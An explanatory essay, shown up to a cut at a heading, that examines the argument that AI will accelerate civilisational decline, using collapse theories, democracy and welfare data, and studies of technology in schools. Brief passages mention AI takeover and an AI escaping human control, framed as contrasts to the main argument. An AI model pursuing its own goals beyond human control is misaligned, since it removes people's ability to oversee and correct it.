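# Will AI accelerate civilisational decline? The pessimistic case and its premises

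## What the pessimistic case claims

Since 2023, some writers on energy, the environment and technology have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will make modern societies' existing troubles worsen faster. In this argument, the pessimistic case, they claim that today's institutions are already failing and that AI strengthens what those institutions already do. They conclude that, under present political and economic conditions, more capable AI will make civilisation decline faster than it otherwise would.

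### The terms

Civilisational decline is a sustained, broad loss of a society's ability to keep its people safe, govern itself and solve shared problems. Collapse is its rapid, severe form. In *Excerpts from the Collapse of Complex Societies*, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter (1988) describes declining societies in which taxes rise while the provinces get less in return, irrigation systems go untended, roads and bridges decay, and the frontier lacks defenders. He writes that overtaxed peasants in the later Roman and Byzantine empires put up little resistance to invaders.

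Tainter measures collapse by lost complexity, meaning fewer ranks, fewer specialists and less central control. He requires the loss to take no more than a few decades, and he calls slower or milder losses "weakness and decline" in a passage that Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on ‘Collapse’* (2021) reproduces. Complexity is an awkward measure because the colonial empires lost a great deal of it in the middle of the twentieth century, and most people would count that as a gain. The philosophers Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo instead define collapse as the loss of a society's ability to maintain essential functions such as security and the rule of law, according to ASU News in *ASU professor calls for more research into 'climate collapse'*.

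An institution is the set of rules, roles and norms that govern a field of activity, such as law or science. An organisation is a concrete body that works within an institution, such as a court or a university. In *Economic Performance Through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1994) calls institutions the rules of the game and organisations the players. He says that piratical organisations will appear if the rules reward piracy, and firms will appear if they reward production. He adds that the speed of economic change depends on how fast people learn, while its direction depends on the rewards they expect from different kinds of knowledge. The pessimistic case applies this distinction to AI, claiming that AI speeds up change but leaves those rewards roughly the same.

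A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, for example, lit streets, then drove factory motors, and later made the computer possible. If AI is a general-purpose technology, its effects will spread beyond one industry. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* draws the pessimistic conclusion that a technology that changes both civilian and military work can worsen dangers it did not cause, such as environmental damage or war between great powers.

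### Three neighbouring claims

The pessimistic case can hold even if AI obeys its users perfectly, though people often confuse it with the fear of an AI takeover, in which a system far more intelligent than any human pursues its own goals and people can no longer stop it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a similar distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Her "decisive" hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that kill humanity or permanently cripple it. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. The pessimistic case resembles the accumulative hypothesis but requires less, since a society can decline without any trigger and may later recover.

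Deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using a drone, is also a separate matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists malicious use alongside competitive deployment and organisational failure, and the pessimistic case mainly concerns the last two. Its typical actor is a respectable organisation doing its job. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a recorded conversation between two writers on global risk, Schmachtenberger and Hagens discuss an agency tasked with ending hunger. Its budget depends on how many people it feeds. Fertilisers and pesticides raise that number, but they also ruin topsoil, kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Nobody at the agency wants this damage, but better tools help it hit its target, and if it held back it would miss the target and lose its funding.

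The pessimistic case is a claim about AI "under present political and economic conditions", and it does not depend on a dislike of technology. Daniel Schmachtenberger, who helped to found the Consilience Project, a research group, dismisses as naive both the belief that technology makes everything better and the belief that life was better without it. He calls himself a techno-pessimist only for as long as present incentives last, and says Facebook would have been totally different without an advertising model. Jem Bendell (2025), in *after the alarm artificial intelligence metacrisis and societal collapse*, connects AI with societal collapse but still accepts its use. He regards redundancies as stressful but not as a reason to reject AI, because former employees using it might outcompete the firms that dismissed them. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and conclude that we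 should keep the technology and change the conditions.

### The five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. Key institutions are already failing.
2. AI strengthens what they already do.
3. Under open competition and unequal control, more capability can lower collective welfare.
4. Correction comes more slowly than harm.
5. The benefits do not make up for this.

An invented city illustrates how the premises fit together. Its planning office approves blocks of flats by checking that each application contains the right documents, and no longer asks whether the buildings are any good (premise 1). AI lets the office clear ten times as many applications (premise 2). Developers who use cheap automated designs undercut those who pay architects, so the careful firms must copy them or close (premise 3). Damp and cracks appear years after the tenants move in, and the council takes years more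 to rewrite its code (premise 4). Meanwhile, the city has many more flats at lower rents, which is a large benefit in a housing shortage. The pessimist has to show that the damage outweighs this benefit (premise 5).

The pessimistic case depends on what "failing" means in premise 1. If an office is failing because it lacks staff, AI that strengthens it will help, but if its rules reward the wrong thing, the same AI will make matters worse. Premises 1 and 2 together point towards decline only in the second case, and a backlog of work looks much the same from outside whatever the cause. AI would also strengthen the institutions that still work, including the auditors, journalists and courts that catch mistakes. The pessimist therefore has to show that AI helps the misdirected parts of a society more than the sound ones.

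Premise 3 describes another way harm can arise, even when organisations are well run. In the example, each developer may be efficient and honest about its costs, and the city still ends up with worse buildings. The argument requires only one of premises 2 and 3 as a source of harm, so refuting just one would not be enough to defeat it. But premise 3 is only that more capability *can* lower welfare. To support a forecast, the pessimist must show that it does so often, and in areas that matter to a society's survival.

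Premise 4 follows from the definition of decline. Decline is sustained, so a harm that voters or judges undo within a year does not count. North gives one reason to expect correction to be slow. Those with the bargaining power to create formal rules shape them to serve their own interests, so the people best placed to fix a bad rule often benefit from it.

Every version of the argument depends on premise 5. Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, AI could still leave society better able to look after itself, through medicine or cheaper energy. Premise 5 is also very close to the conclusion, and evidence of harm alone cannot establish it, because the benefits have to be counted too.

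The word "accelerates" adds a requirement of its own, because it compares two worlds. Suppose that a single number could sum up a society's capacity, and that it rose or fell by these invented amounts each year:

| Yearly change without AI | Yearly change with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −1.5 | Accelerates decline |
| −1.0 | −0.6 | Slows decline |
| +0.5 | −0.3 | Starts a decline |
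| +1.0 | +0.4 | Slows improvement |

Only the top row of the table matches the pessimistic claim. A society that adopts AI and keeps getting worse may belong in the row below, where AI is helping but other forces are causing the decline. The table also shows why the claim needs premise 1. If institutions are improving, AI might start a decline, but it could not accelerate one. The right comparison is with a world that has the same wars, debts and ageing populations but no AI, rather than with the world as it was in 2022. Nobody can observe that world, so researchers have to estimate it by comparing early adopters with late ones or by looking at the effects of earlier technologies.

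### Where the case comes from

Schmachtenberger set out the fullest early version in May 2023, in a conversation of more than three hours with Nate Hagens, an educator who hosts the podcast *The Great Simplification*. Hagens describes the world economy as a "superorganism" in which people organise themselves around profit, profit adds up to economic growth, and growth needs energy, materials and technology. The market steers this process without accounting for the fossil fuels, aquifers and forests that it uses up. Schmachtenberger uses the term "metacrisis", which The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis* explains as the idea that many global dangers share structural causes, including perverse economic incentives and races in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

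His argument starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Goals usually cover only a few measures and benefit a few people, he says, and the harms fall on whatever the goal leaves out. Competition then forces people to adopt powerful tools. He imagines a people who refuse to yoke and whip oxen because they revere the buffalo. They grow less food than neighbours who plough, so their population stays smaller and they lose when the two come into conflict. In his account, AI can be combined with nearly every other tool, and a system that searches a chemical database for drugs can also search it for poisons. AI therefore increases the power of every actor to pursue every motive, and most of those actors are already under pressure from quarterly profits, elections or military rivals. He counts an AI escaping human control as one more danger among many, and describes AI in ordinary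 use as "an accelerant to all of them".

Hagens illustrates this with mining. Some deposits cost slightly too much to work. If AI makes extraction more efficient, they become profitable and companies mine them. Hagens calls this pattern Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed it in steam engines. By his figures, energy efficiency has risen by 36% since 1990 and energy use by 63%. These numbers are consistent with his view but do not prove it, since population and incomes also grew and would have pushed up energy use anyway.

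Schmachtenberger grants that AI may help to cure cancers, improve batteries and speed up work on fusion, and says that a parent with a dying daughter would rightly hate to hear of any slowdown. But he states that under present incentives the good effects of new technology do not outweigh the push towards catastrophe. This is premise 5, which he supports with history and reasoning about incentives, without tallying the benefits and harms. The solution he proposes is a "third attractor", a form of collective decision-making that avoids both runaway competition and a central authority with total power, though he does not claim to know how to build it.

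Richard Heinberg, who writes on energy and the environment, took up the argument a few weeks later in an essay for Common Dreams. He explicitly contrasted his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the idea that AI will take over. Even if Yudkowsky is wrong, Heinberg wrote, AI will probably accelerate everything that humans already do. He describes a society heading for a cliff. If it speeds up, it reaches the edge sooner and has less time to turn, which adds a reason to believe premise 4 to Schmachtenberger's account. He names four earlier accelerators: money, metal weapons, communication tools from writing to social media, and fossil fuels. By his figures, population and energy use per person each grew eightfold in two centuries, so total energy use grew about 64-fold.

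That list supports the idea that some technologies speed up a whole society, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the change is for better or worse. Writing and printing spread science along with propaganda, and an eightfold rise in population means far more children lived to grow up. Heinberg thinks the harms from this growth are only now appearing, and he may be right about topsoil and climate. But his only argument that machines "probably can't diminish" the threat significantly is that they lack wisdom.

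"Slopworld 2035", a scenario posted to an internet forum in 2025, describes a disaster caused by much weaker AI. In the story, a corporation named Vastum buys an architecture firm, dismisses 99% of its architects and sells buildings designed by chatbot. The chatbot only fills in a form, and conventional software then fits prefabricated rooms together. One developer's block has its basement in the wrong place, no boiler room and permanent mould. He still makes more money than he would have with a proper architect, because the design was cheap and the tenants have nowhere else to go. The same happens in other professions. Companies and politicians discredit the experts who object, and flying becomes less safe after 90% of air traffic controllers lose their jobs. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

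The scenario's author calls it very unlikely and says that suppressing the public backlash would take a sharp turn towards oligarchy. The scenario also assumes that AI progress stalls in most fields, which has not happened. The opening episode requires neither condition. The person who chooses the cheap design keeps the saving, and people who had no say in the purchase live with the faults. That can happen with mediocre or excellent AI, as long as buyers trust it more than they should.

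Hagens has kept to his position. In The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026) he describes AI as the superorganism "building its own cognitive layer". Other authors have since worked on single premises, often without sharing his views on energy:

- **Premise 2:** The legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey examine what AI does to institutions from within, and *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that advanced AI need only speed up contradictions already present in human systems.
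- **Premise 3:** Work on gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, develops the part about unequal control.
- **Premise 4:** Kasirzadeh and Adam Bales, with his model of interacting crises, ask how harms build up, while *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that institutional damage may be deep before job losses show in tax receipts. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out a public that notices and fights back.
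- **Premise 5:** The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed political and economic dangers, yet allows that AI may bring a superabundant world with unprecedented freedom, in which case the premise would be false.

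## Whether today's societies are already declining

AI can only accelerate a decline that has already begun, so the pessimistic case depends on premise 1, that key institutions are already failing. People who defend this premise usually combine a theory of how societies decline with data on the state of the world. Joseph Tainter, Peter Turchin and Luke Kemp offer the best-known recent theories. They disagree about the cause of decline and therefore about what AI would do.

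### Tainter: the rising cost of solving problems

In *Social complexity and sustainability*, Tainter (2006) argues that societies become complex by solving problems. When a society faces an invasion or a food shortage, it adds specialists, rules, layers of management or new technology. This usually works, but every addition takes labour, money or energy for as long as the society keeps it. People try the least demanding solutions first, so later ones take more resources for the same benefit. Eventually, adding more resources achieves very little, and a shock that the society could once have absorbed may cause it to collapse.

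His example from American dairy farming shows the pattern on a small scale. Between 1850 and 1910, farmers began milking through the winter, fed their cows better and kept their barns cleaner. The yield per cow rose by 50%, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%, so each cow took about 80% more work. In the interview *Fragile, impermanent things*, Tainter describes the same process in Rome. In the third century the empire enlarged its army and government to meet new threats, and peasants supported both with their crops. The empire kept spending more just to maintain what it already had.

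Tainter does not think collapse must follow. A society can instead simplify itself, or it can keep growing more complex if it finds more energy to support the added complexity. He believes that complexity has, on balance, made people better off.

Tainter's theory therefore leaves the effect of AI open. Suppose that a tax office spends £10 million a year to prevent £12 million of fraud. If AI cuts its costs to £4 million, the net benefit rises from £2 million to £8 million, and the office can afford to solve other problems. But if fraudsters adopt AI too, the office may have to spend £10 million again to prevent the same losses, and it would have more machinery to maintain. On Tainter's account, AI could help most in research. He told Utah State University that research teams have grown while patents per inventor have dropped, and that "barring unforeseen developments" the system will become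 unproductive or unaffordable. AI that does research well could be such a development.

Critics say Tainter's central idea is hard to pin down. *Fall of Rome in Collapse Theory* points out that he leaves it unclear whether complexity is one part of a society or a feature of the whole. His measures are also questionable. He calculates the productivity of American health care by dividing life expectancy by the share of national output spent on health. This ratio can fall for decades while people live longer, because spending can rise by a far larger proportion than lifespans can. He also uses figures, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, showing that a dollar invested in energy production yielded 18% less energy in 1976 than in 1960, but that series ends three years after the 1973 oil shock. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) builds on Tainter's idea by modelling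 a society as a chain of energy stocks, but still calls the origins of collapse "the object of an unresolved debate".

### Turchin: hardship, surplus elites and debt

Turchin explains decline by conflict between people. He extended a theory by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, which Kemp summarises in a conversation with The Great Simplification (2025). In this theory, as inequality grows, a "wealth pump" moves income from ordinary people to the rich. The number of rich and ambitious people then grows faster than the number of powerful positions, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out turn against the government and find followers among people whose living standards have fallen. If the state is deep in debt, it cannot pay for relief or loyal soldiers.

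Turchin expresses this as a product:

political stress = popular hardship × competition among elites × weakness of state finances

The three pressures are multiplied together because they reinforce one another. If each is 1 in a calm year, stress is also 1. If all three rise by 30%, stress rises to about 2.2 (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). But if hardship halves while the other two rise by 30%, stress falls to about 0.85.

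On this model, AI would raise stress if it left lawyers, programmers and new graduates competing for fewer good jobs while its profits went to a small group of owners. It would lower stress if it made necessities cheaper or raised tax receipts. The effect depends on who receives the gains, and even a rich society could become unstable if they went to very few people.

In 2010 Turchin forecast that political instability in the United States would rise towards a peak around 2020. The forecast was good, but one success cannot confirm a theory of history. Many historians doubt that anyone can turn patchy records from distant societies into reliable numbers. For example, in 2019 Turchin and his colleagues used his database, Seshat, to argue in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies became complex. They retracted the paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that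 it had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. The error concerned religion and does not refute his theory of instability, but early records of wages and elite numbers have similar gaps. Kemp's reservation is that elites cooperate in factions as well as compete, as when rival fossil fuel companies lobby together against climate policy.

### Kemp: unequal, extractive states

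Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, published *Goliath's Curse* in 2025. "Goliath" is his name for a society built on domination. Goliaths arise where rulers can seize and store a resource such as grain, a small group controls the best weapons, and people cannot easily leave. Rulers then take more and more from their subjects, neighbours and the land.

Roman conquests at first brought the capital free grain and an end to its taxes. Later conquests cost more and yielded less, while silver mines in Spain were running out. Growing inequality also encouraged corruption and fighting among the elite. The few people who ended up with power had little wish to change a system that served them well, so they responded badly to warnings. Eventually a drought, war or epidemic brought down a state that might have survived it earlier.

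In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer recounts Kemp's example of Çatalhöyük, a settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey. For roughly a thousand years, its people lived in houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food. Then house sizes diverged. Inequality doubled within three centuries, by economists' estimates, and a few centuries later the settlement was empty.

Kemp expects AI to strengthen all three supports of a Goliath. Data would replace grain, autonomous weapons would replace bronze swords, and mass surveillance would replace the deserts and rivers that once kept people from leaving. He thinks this "silicon Goliath" could emerge even if living standards rise and the world avoids catastrophe. Such a society might still keep its people safe and fed, but it would have lost much of its ability to govern itself, which is one part of decline.

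Kemp's evidence that inequality causes collapse is weaker than it first appears. He cites a study of 48 past societies in which inequality averaged about three quarters of the theoretical maximum, and he notes that Rome was typical. If most societies were that unequal, then high inequality preceded long periods of survival as well as collapses. Kemp needs to show that inequality *rose* more before collapses than at other times. Collapses are also rare, making up only a small part of his database of roughly 440 states. According to a review of *Goliath's Curse* excerpted on Book Marks, Kemp concedes that the book's early section contains "a lot of educated guesswork".

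Historians object most strongly to his claim that collapse often helped ordinary people. After Rome fell, he told the *Guardian* journalist Damian Carrington (2025) in *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, "people actually got taller and healthier". The historian Bret Devereaux, in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), calls the fall catastrophic for most people. Archaeologists who survey the countryside of the western empire find far fewer inhabited sites from the later period, often by half or more. Devereaux thinks the drop is too large and consistent to be explained by people moving into wooden houses that left little trace, though some may have done so. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes what the survivors lost in *The Fall of Rome*, an extract published by Oxford University Press. A north Italian peasant under Roman rule might have eaten off tableware from near Naples and slept under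 a tiled roof. Western Europe did not produce such good pottery in such quantity again for some 800 years.

Skeletal evidence, however, supports Kemp. Devereaux first cited measurements showing that people became shorter in the fifth century. He later added a note about a larger 2019 study, which found that heights fell as the Roman population grew and recovered as it shrank. The study attributes this to diseases that spread through crowded towns and along trade routes. *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire*, from Book and Sword, includes a chart that also shows the lowest heights during Roman dominance. So the survivors were probably taller and almost certainly poorer in goods, and there were far fewer of them. Even with fifteen centuries of hindsight, historians reach different verdicts depending on what they measure, and verdicts on today's societies also depend on which figures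 are used.

### Measures of democracy

The largest dataset on democracy comes from V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. It combines the quality of elections and political freedoms with limits on the government's power, such as independent courts and an effective legislature. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, calculate the world average in several ways:

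| How countries count | Peak year | Fall from peak to 2025 | The 2025 level matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 2000 | Over 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

Weighting countries by population can reverse the apparent trend. In an invented example, the democracy score of a country of 100 million people falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the scores of four countries of 5 million each rise from 0.4 to 0.5. The average across countries rises from 0.48 to 0.50, but the average weighted by population falls from 0.73 to 0.50. Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population because democracy is rule by the people. This is reasonable, but India and the United States then drive much of the result.

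The trend also depends on the starting year. The world had 36 democracies in 1975, 95 in 2016 and 87 in 2025, so the number has more than doubled since 1975 but fallen since 2016. These data clearly show a recent move away from democracy. In 2005, 27 countries were becoming more democratic and 12 less so. By 2025 the figures were 18 and 44. In the United States, the score for the legislature's ability to check the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, although the scores for elections held steady.

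Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on 25 indicators of political rights and civil liberties, reports a similar trend. Its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) lists 54 countries that got worse during the year and 35 that improved. Media freedom, personal expression and due process have suffered most over the two decades, according to its *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026). The share of people living in countries Freedom House rates "Free" has dropped from 46% to 21% in that time. Much of that drop came in 2021, when the organisation moved India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, to "Partly Free".

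Both projects rely on expert judgement, and experts who constantly read about democratic decline may rate countries lower as a result. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested this in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) using more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern autocrats often weaken courts and the press while still holding competitive elections, which would not show up in such measures. Events in the United States in 2025 fit that reply.

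### Trust, war, the environment and debt

Trust surveys rely on the public's answers rather than expert judgement. In 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked people in 30 countries to rate their trust in their national government from 0 to 10. About 44% reported low or no trust, and 39% reported moderately high or high trust. Low trust makes governing harder, but it can also be a sensible response to a bad government, so it is an ambiguous sign of decline.

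The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 state-based conflicts in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. It counts a conflict as state-based if at least one side is a government and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a year, so a border clash with 25 deaths counts as much as the war in Ukraine. Deaths from organised violence since 1989 were highest in 1994, because of the genocide in Rwanda.

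Environmental scientists have proposed nine "planetary boundaries" for pressures such as carbon dioxide, fertiliser run-off and species loss. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and lasting damage. They judged that humanity had crossed six by 2023 and seven by 2025. This is the strongest evidence for premise 1, because governments have known about this shared problem for decades. One exception is the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that damaged it.

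Public debt has also grown. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund projected that governments' debts would exceed the world's annual output by 2029, for the first time since the late 1940s. Turchin includes debt because it limits what a state can do in the next emergency. But Britain owed more than twice its annual output after the Second World War and still founded the National Health Service.

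### Measures of welfare

By contrast, measures of health and poverty have improved. The United Nations estimates that deaths before the age of five fell from about 93 per 1,000 children in 1990 to 37 in 2023. Global life expectancy rose from about 65 years in 1995 to 73 in 2024. The World Bank estimates that extreme poverty, now defined as living on less than $3 a day, fell from more than two in five people in 1990 to about one in ten in 2025. Kemp told Wismayer that vaccines, low infant mortality and a literacy rate above 80% are "genuine achievements to be celebrated", though he gives much of the credit to unions and public health campaigns.

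These averages also hide differences between places and periods. The number of very poor people in sub-Saharan Africa has grown since 1990, even as the world total has fallen sharply. American life expectancy dropped from 78.8 years in 2019 to 76.4 in 2021, then rose to 78.4 by 2023. An observer could have used this data to argue that the country was declining in 2021 or recovering in 2023.

A pessimist can reply that welfare is a trailing indicator. People may stay healthy for years while the institutions that protect them decay, just as a family can live well for a time on its savings. This is a fair point about climate and soil, but it is less convincing about child mortality. Child mortality has kept falling for more than three decades, which depends on clinics, vaccines and clean water reaching new children every year, so the institutions that provide them are still working.

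Premise 1 is therefore true of some institutions and false of others. Self-government has weakened in many countries since the early 2000s, and governments have failed to contain several kinds of environmental damage. Over much the same period, health has improved and poverty has fallen in most of the world. Kemp does not think that collapse has begun, and says only that "we're likely heading towards a decline". The evidence supports the claim that AI is entering some societies whose political institutions are getting worse, but not the broader claim that civilisation as a whole was already declining when AI arrived.

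### The conditions AI enters

The pessimistic case also rests on "present political and economic conditions". One of these is rivalry between states. Nuclear stockpiles are growing again after decades of cuts, and a government that fears its rivals has a reason to adopt military AI before it is sure the system is safe. Another is polarisation. V-Dem scores countries on deliberation, which covers whether leaders publicly justify their decisions and respect their opponents. Over the past decade this score worsened in 26 countries and improved in 11. Parties that reject each other's reasons will find it harder to agree on rules for a new technology.

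The money behind AI comes from a few companies. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, Fortune, October 2026). Together, the four plan to spend as much as $740 billion. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) adds Oracle and counts future commitments, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. It reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

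Borrowing fills part of the gap. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that this borrowing is adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. Both firms then look healthier than they would on sales to outside customers alone, and if one gets into trouble, so does the other.

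Even if those four firms had issued all the bonds, $300 billion would cover only about two fifths of their planned spending, so debt is not AI's main source of funding. But a company that has borrowed to build data centres must find paying users before the repayments fall due, whether or not hospitals, schools and courts have learned to use its products well. This gives the pessimist a reason to expect hasty adoption. Debt could also undermine the pessimist's forecast, because the Bank said share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect. If those profits disappoint, lenders may withdraw, and the spending that drives AI progress would slow in the middle of a financial crisis.

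## How technology amplifies the organisations that use it

Premise 2 of the pessimistic case is that AI strengthens what institutions already do. It applies the amplification thesis, an older idea that technology mainly magnifies its users' aims and abilities, good or bad. Philip Agre developed one version while studying the internet's role in American politics, and Kentaro Toyama arrived at another after running technology projects in India.

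### Agre: old aims, unequal gains

In the 1990s many writers expected the internet to push politics in a single direction. Some thought it would replace parliaments with referendums, others that it would let central governments tighten their hold on distant regions. Agre (2002), in *Real-Time Politics*, objected that both groups had left out the people who would use it. An institution gives its members goals, such as winning an election, and customary ways of pursuing them. When a new tool appears, members adopt it where it helps with those goals and probably ignore it where it does not fit their routines. Agre cites the sociologist Claude Fischer, who found that Americans in the early twentieth century used the telephone to pursue their existing goals more fully.

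Agre is explicit that amplification can change institutions. He contrasts his model with a "reinforcement model", which he finds in a 1982 study of computers in American local government. The researchers found that local politics shaped how officials set up the computers, so power stayed with those who already held it. Agre thinks this outcome is possible but far from certain, because an institution contains many opposing forces and a new tool will not strengthen them all equally. The old balance may then fail. Institutions "may implode", he writes, or break up and re-form, or rivals may take over their work.

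A hypothetical benefits agency sends out 1,000 demands for repayment each month, and its appeals staff have time to review 500 of them. New software triples the number of demands to 3,000 but helps the appeals staff review only 600. The share that anyone checks falls from a half to a fifth. Nobody at the agency has changed their aims, and the appeals staff are more productive, but the agency now makes many more mistakes that nobody catches.

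Agre's examples show how hard such effects are to predict. Cheaper opinion research helps candidates find the voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. But the parties that draw electoral boundaries can use the same research to create safe seats, and he judged that the second effect had overwhelmed the first in most American congressional districts. He also worried about appeal courts, which look for patterns in decisions that judges have reached separately. If every lawyer consults the same database, agreement between those decisions may only reflect their shared source. The same worry would apply if most lawyers consulted a handful of AI models.

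Agre's model gives the pessimistic case some support, because it shows how an institution can break down even though nobody in it has become greedier or less competent. But Agre also warns that the internet strengthened hundreds or thousands of forces, many of them in conflict, and that nobody has enough information to work out their net effect. The pessimistic case depends on knowing such a net effect, because it claims that AI strengthens harmful forces more than helpful ones across a whole society. Agre's model gives no reason to expect this or the opposite.

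### Toyama: technology multiplies what is there

Toyama, a computer scientist, helped to found Microsoft's research laboratory in Bangalore in 2005 and spent about five years there looking for ways to use technology to help poor communities. In his book *Geek Heresy* (2015), he argues that technology multiplies human ability and intent but cannot replace them, which he calls the law of amplification.

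In Indian schools, several children often crowded around one computer while one of them held the mouse. For one project, Toyama's team gave each child a mouse and a separate cursor on the screen, and the children in their trials learned well. Outside the trials, results depended on the school. After overseeing at least ten education projects, Toyama concluded that no device made up for poorly trained teachers or a head teacher who did not care.

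Digital Green, which grew out of the same laboratory, did much better. Farmers appeared in short videos that demonstrated a technique, and a local facilitator showed the videos to their neighbours and led a discussion. In a trial across 16 villages, farmers took up some of the practices about seven times as often as under the usual visits by advisers, and each adoption cost about a tenth as much. The project worked through a local charity that farmers already trusted, and Toyama credits the charity as much as the videos.

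To see what the law implies, suppose that a tool doubles a school's effect on test scores. A good school that used to raise scores by 10 points now raises them by 20, and a weak one goes from 2 points to 4. Both improve, but the gap between them grows from 8 points to 16. A school that was lowering scores by 3 points now lowers them by 6. Toyama attributes such gaps to differences in people's access to technology, their ability to use it and what they want to do with it.

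His evidence comes mostly from projects he ran or visited, and he chose which ones to describe. He can use these cases to show convincingly that a computer did not rescue a particular school, but not to estimate how often technology makes up for weak institutions elsewhere.

### What would refute the thesis

The amplification thesis can be tested only if someone measures an organisation's aims and abilities before it adopts a tool. Otherwise, defenders of the thesis can infer the organisation's real aims from whether the tool did harm or good, and the thesis will fit either result.

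Two kinds of result would count against the claim that technology amplifies the organisations that use it. The first is that weak organisations gain at least as much as strong ones, which would mean that the tool replaces ability rather than multiplying it. This would support the pessimist's opponents. The second is that the tool has much the same effect wherever people use it and whatever they want from it, which would mean that its design matters more than its users. This could support either side, depending on the effect.

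### Computers and AI in schools

Schools are a good place to study this effect because researchers can allocate computers at random and then test the pupils. The best-known disappointing result came from Peru, where the government gave laptops to children in poor rural areas. Julian Cristia and colleagues compared schools in roughly 318 communities after about 15 months. Schools in the programme had more than one computer per pupil, against roughly one for every eight pupils in the other schools, but their pupils did no better in mathematics or reading. Toyama would have predicted this, because the teachers had received little help with the machines.

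An experiment by Leigh Linden in the Indian state of Gujarat is harder to fit into his scheme. A charity with a good record ran the schools. In some of them, a mathematics program replaced part of the normal lesson, and pupils scored 0.57 standard deviations lower than those without it, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 28th percentile. In other schools, children used the program outside lesson time, and their scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations. The organisation, its aims and the software were the same in both versions, but only the first took time away from a good teacher.

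A study by Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian contradicts the thesis more directly. They held a lottery for free places at after-school centres in Delhi, where children used software that adjusted to their level and also had some teaching in small groups. After four and a half months, the winners were 0.37 standard deviations ahead of the losers in mathematics and 0.23 ahead in Hindi. The weakest pupils had been making almost no progress at school, yet they gained about as much from the centres as the strongest. The software worked partly because it taught children at the level they had reached, which the schools were failing to do. Toyama could rightly reply that competent people ran the centres, but the new service still made up for failing schools without those schools having to improve first.

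Two versions of the same AI model can have different effects on similar pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. A second group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided handing over answers, and a third practised without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks during practice by 48%, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. In a later exam taken without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the third group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as that group.

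A Stanford review published in November 2026 reached a compatible but weaker result from many more studies. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers it found could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This is partly what the amplification thesis predicts, since students who want to understand the material will ask AI for different things than students who want to finish the task. The review does not settle whether AI widens the gap between good and bad schools, which is the most important question for the pessimistic case.

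Together, the school experiments support a modest version of premise 2. Giving people a tool rarely changes what their organisation is trying to do, and a badly run school usually stays badly run. But a tool's effect also depends on its design and on what it displaces. Sometimes a tool can do a failing organisation's job well enough to help the people the organisation was letting down.

### The cotton gin

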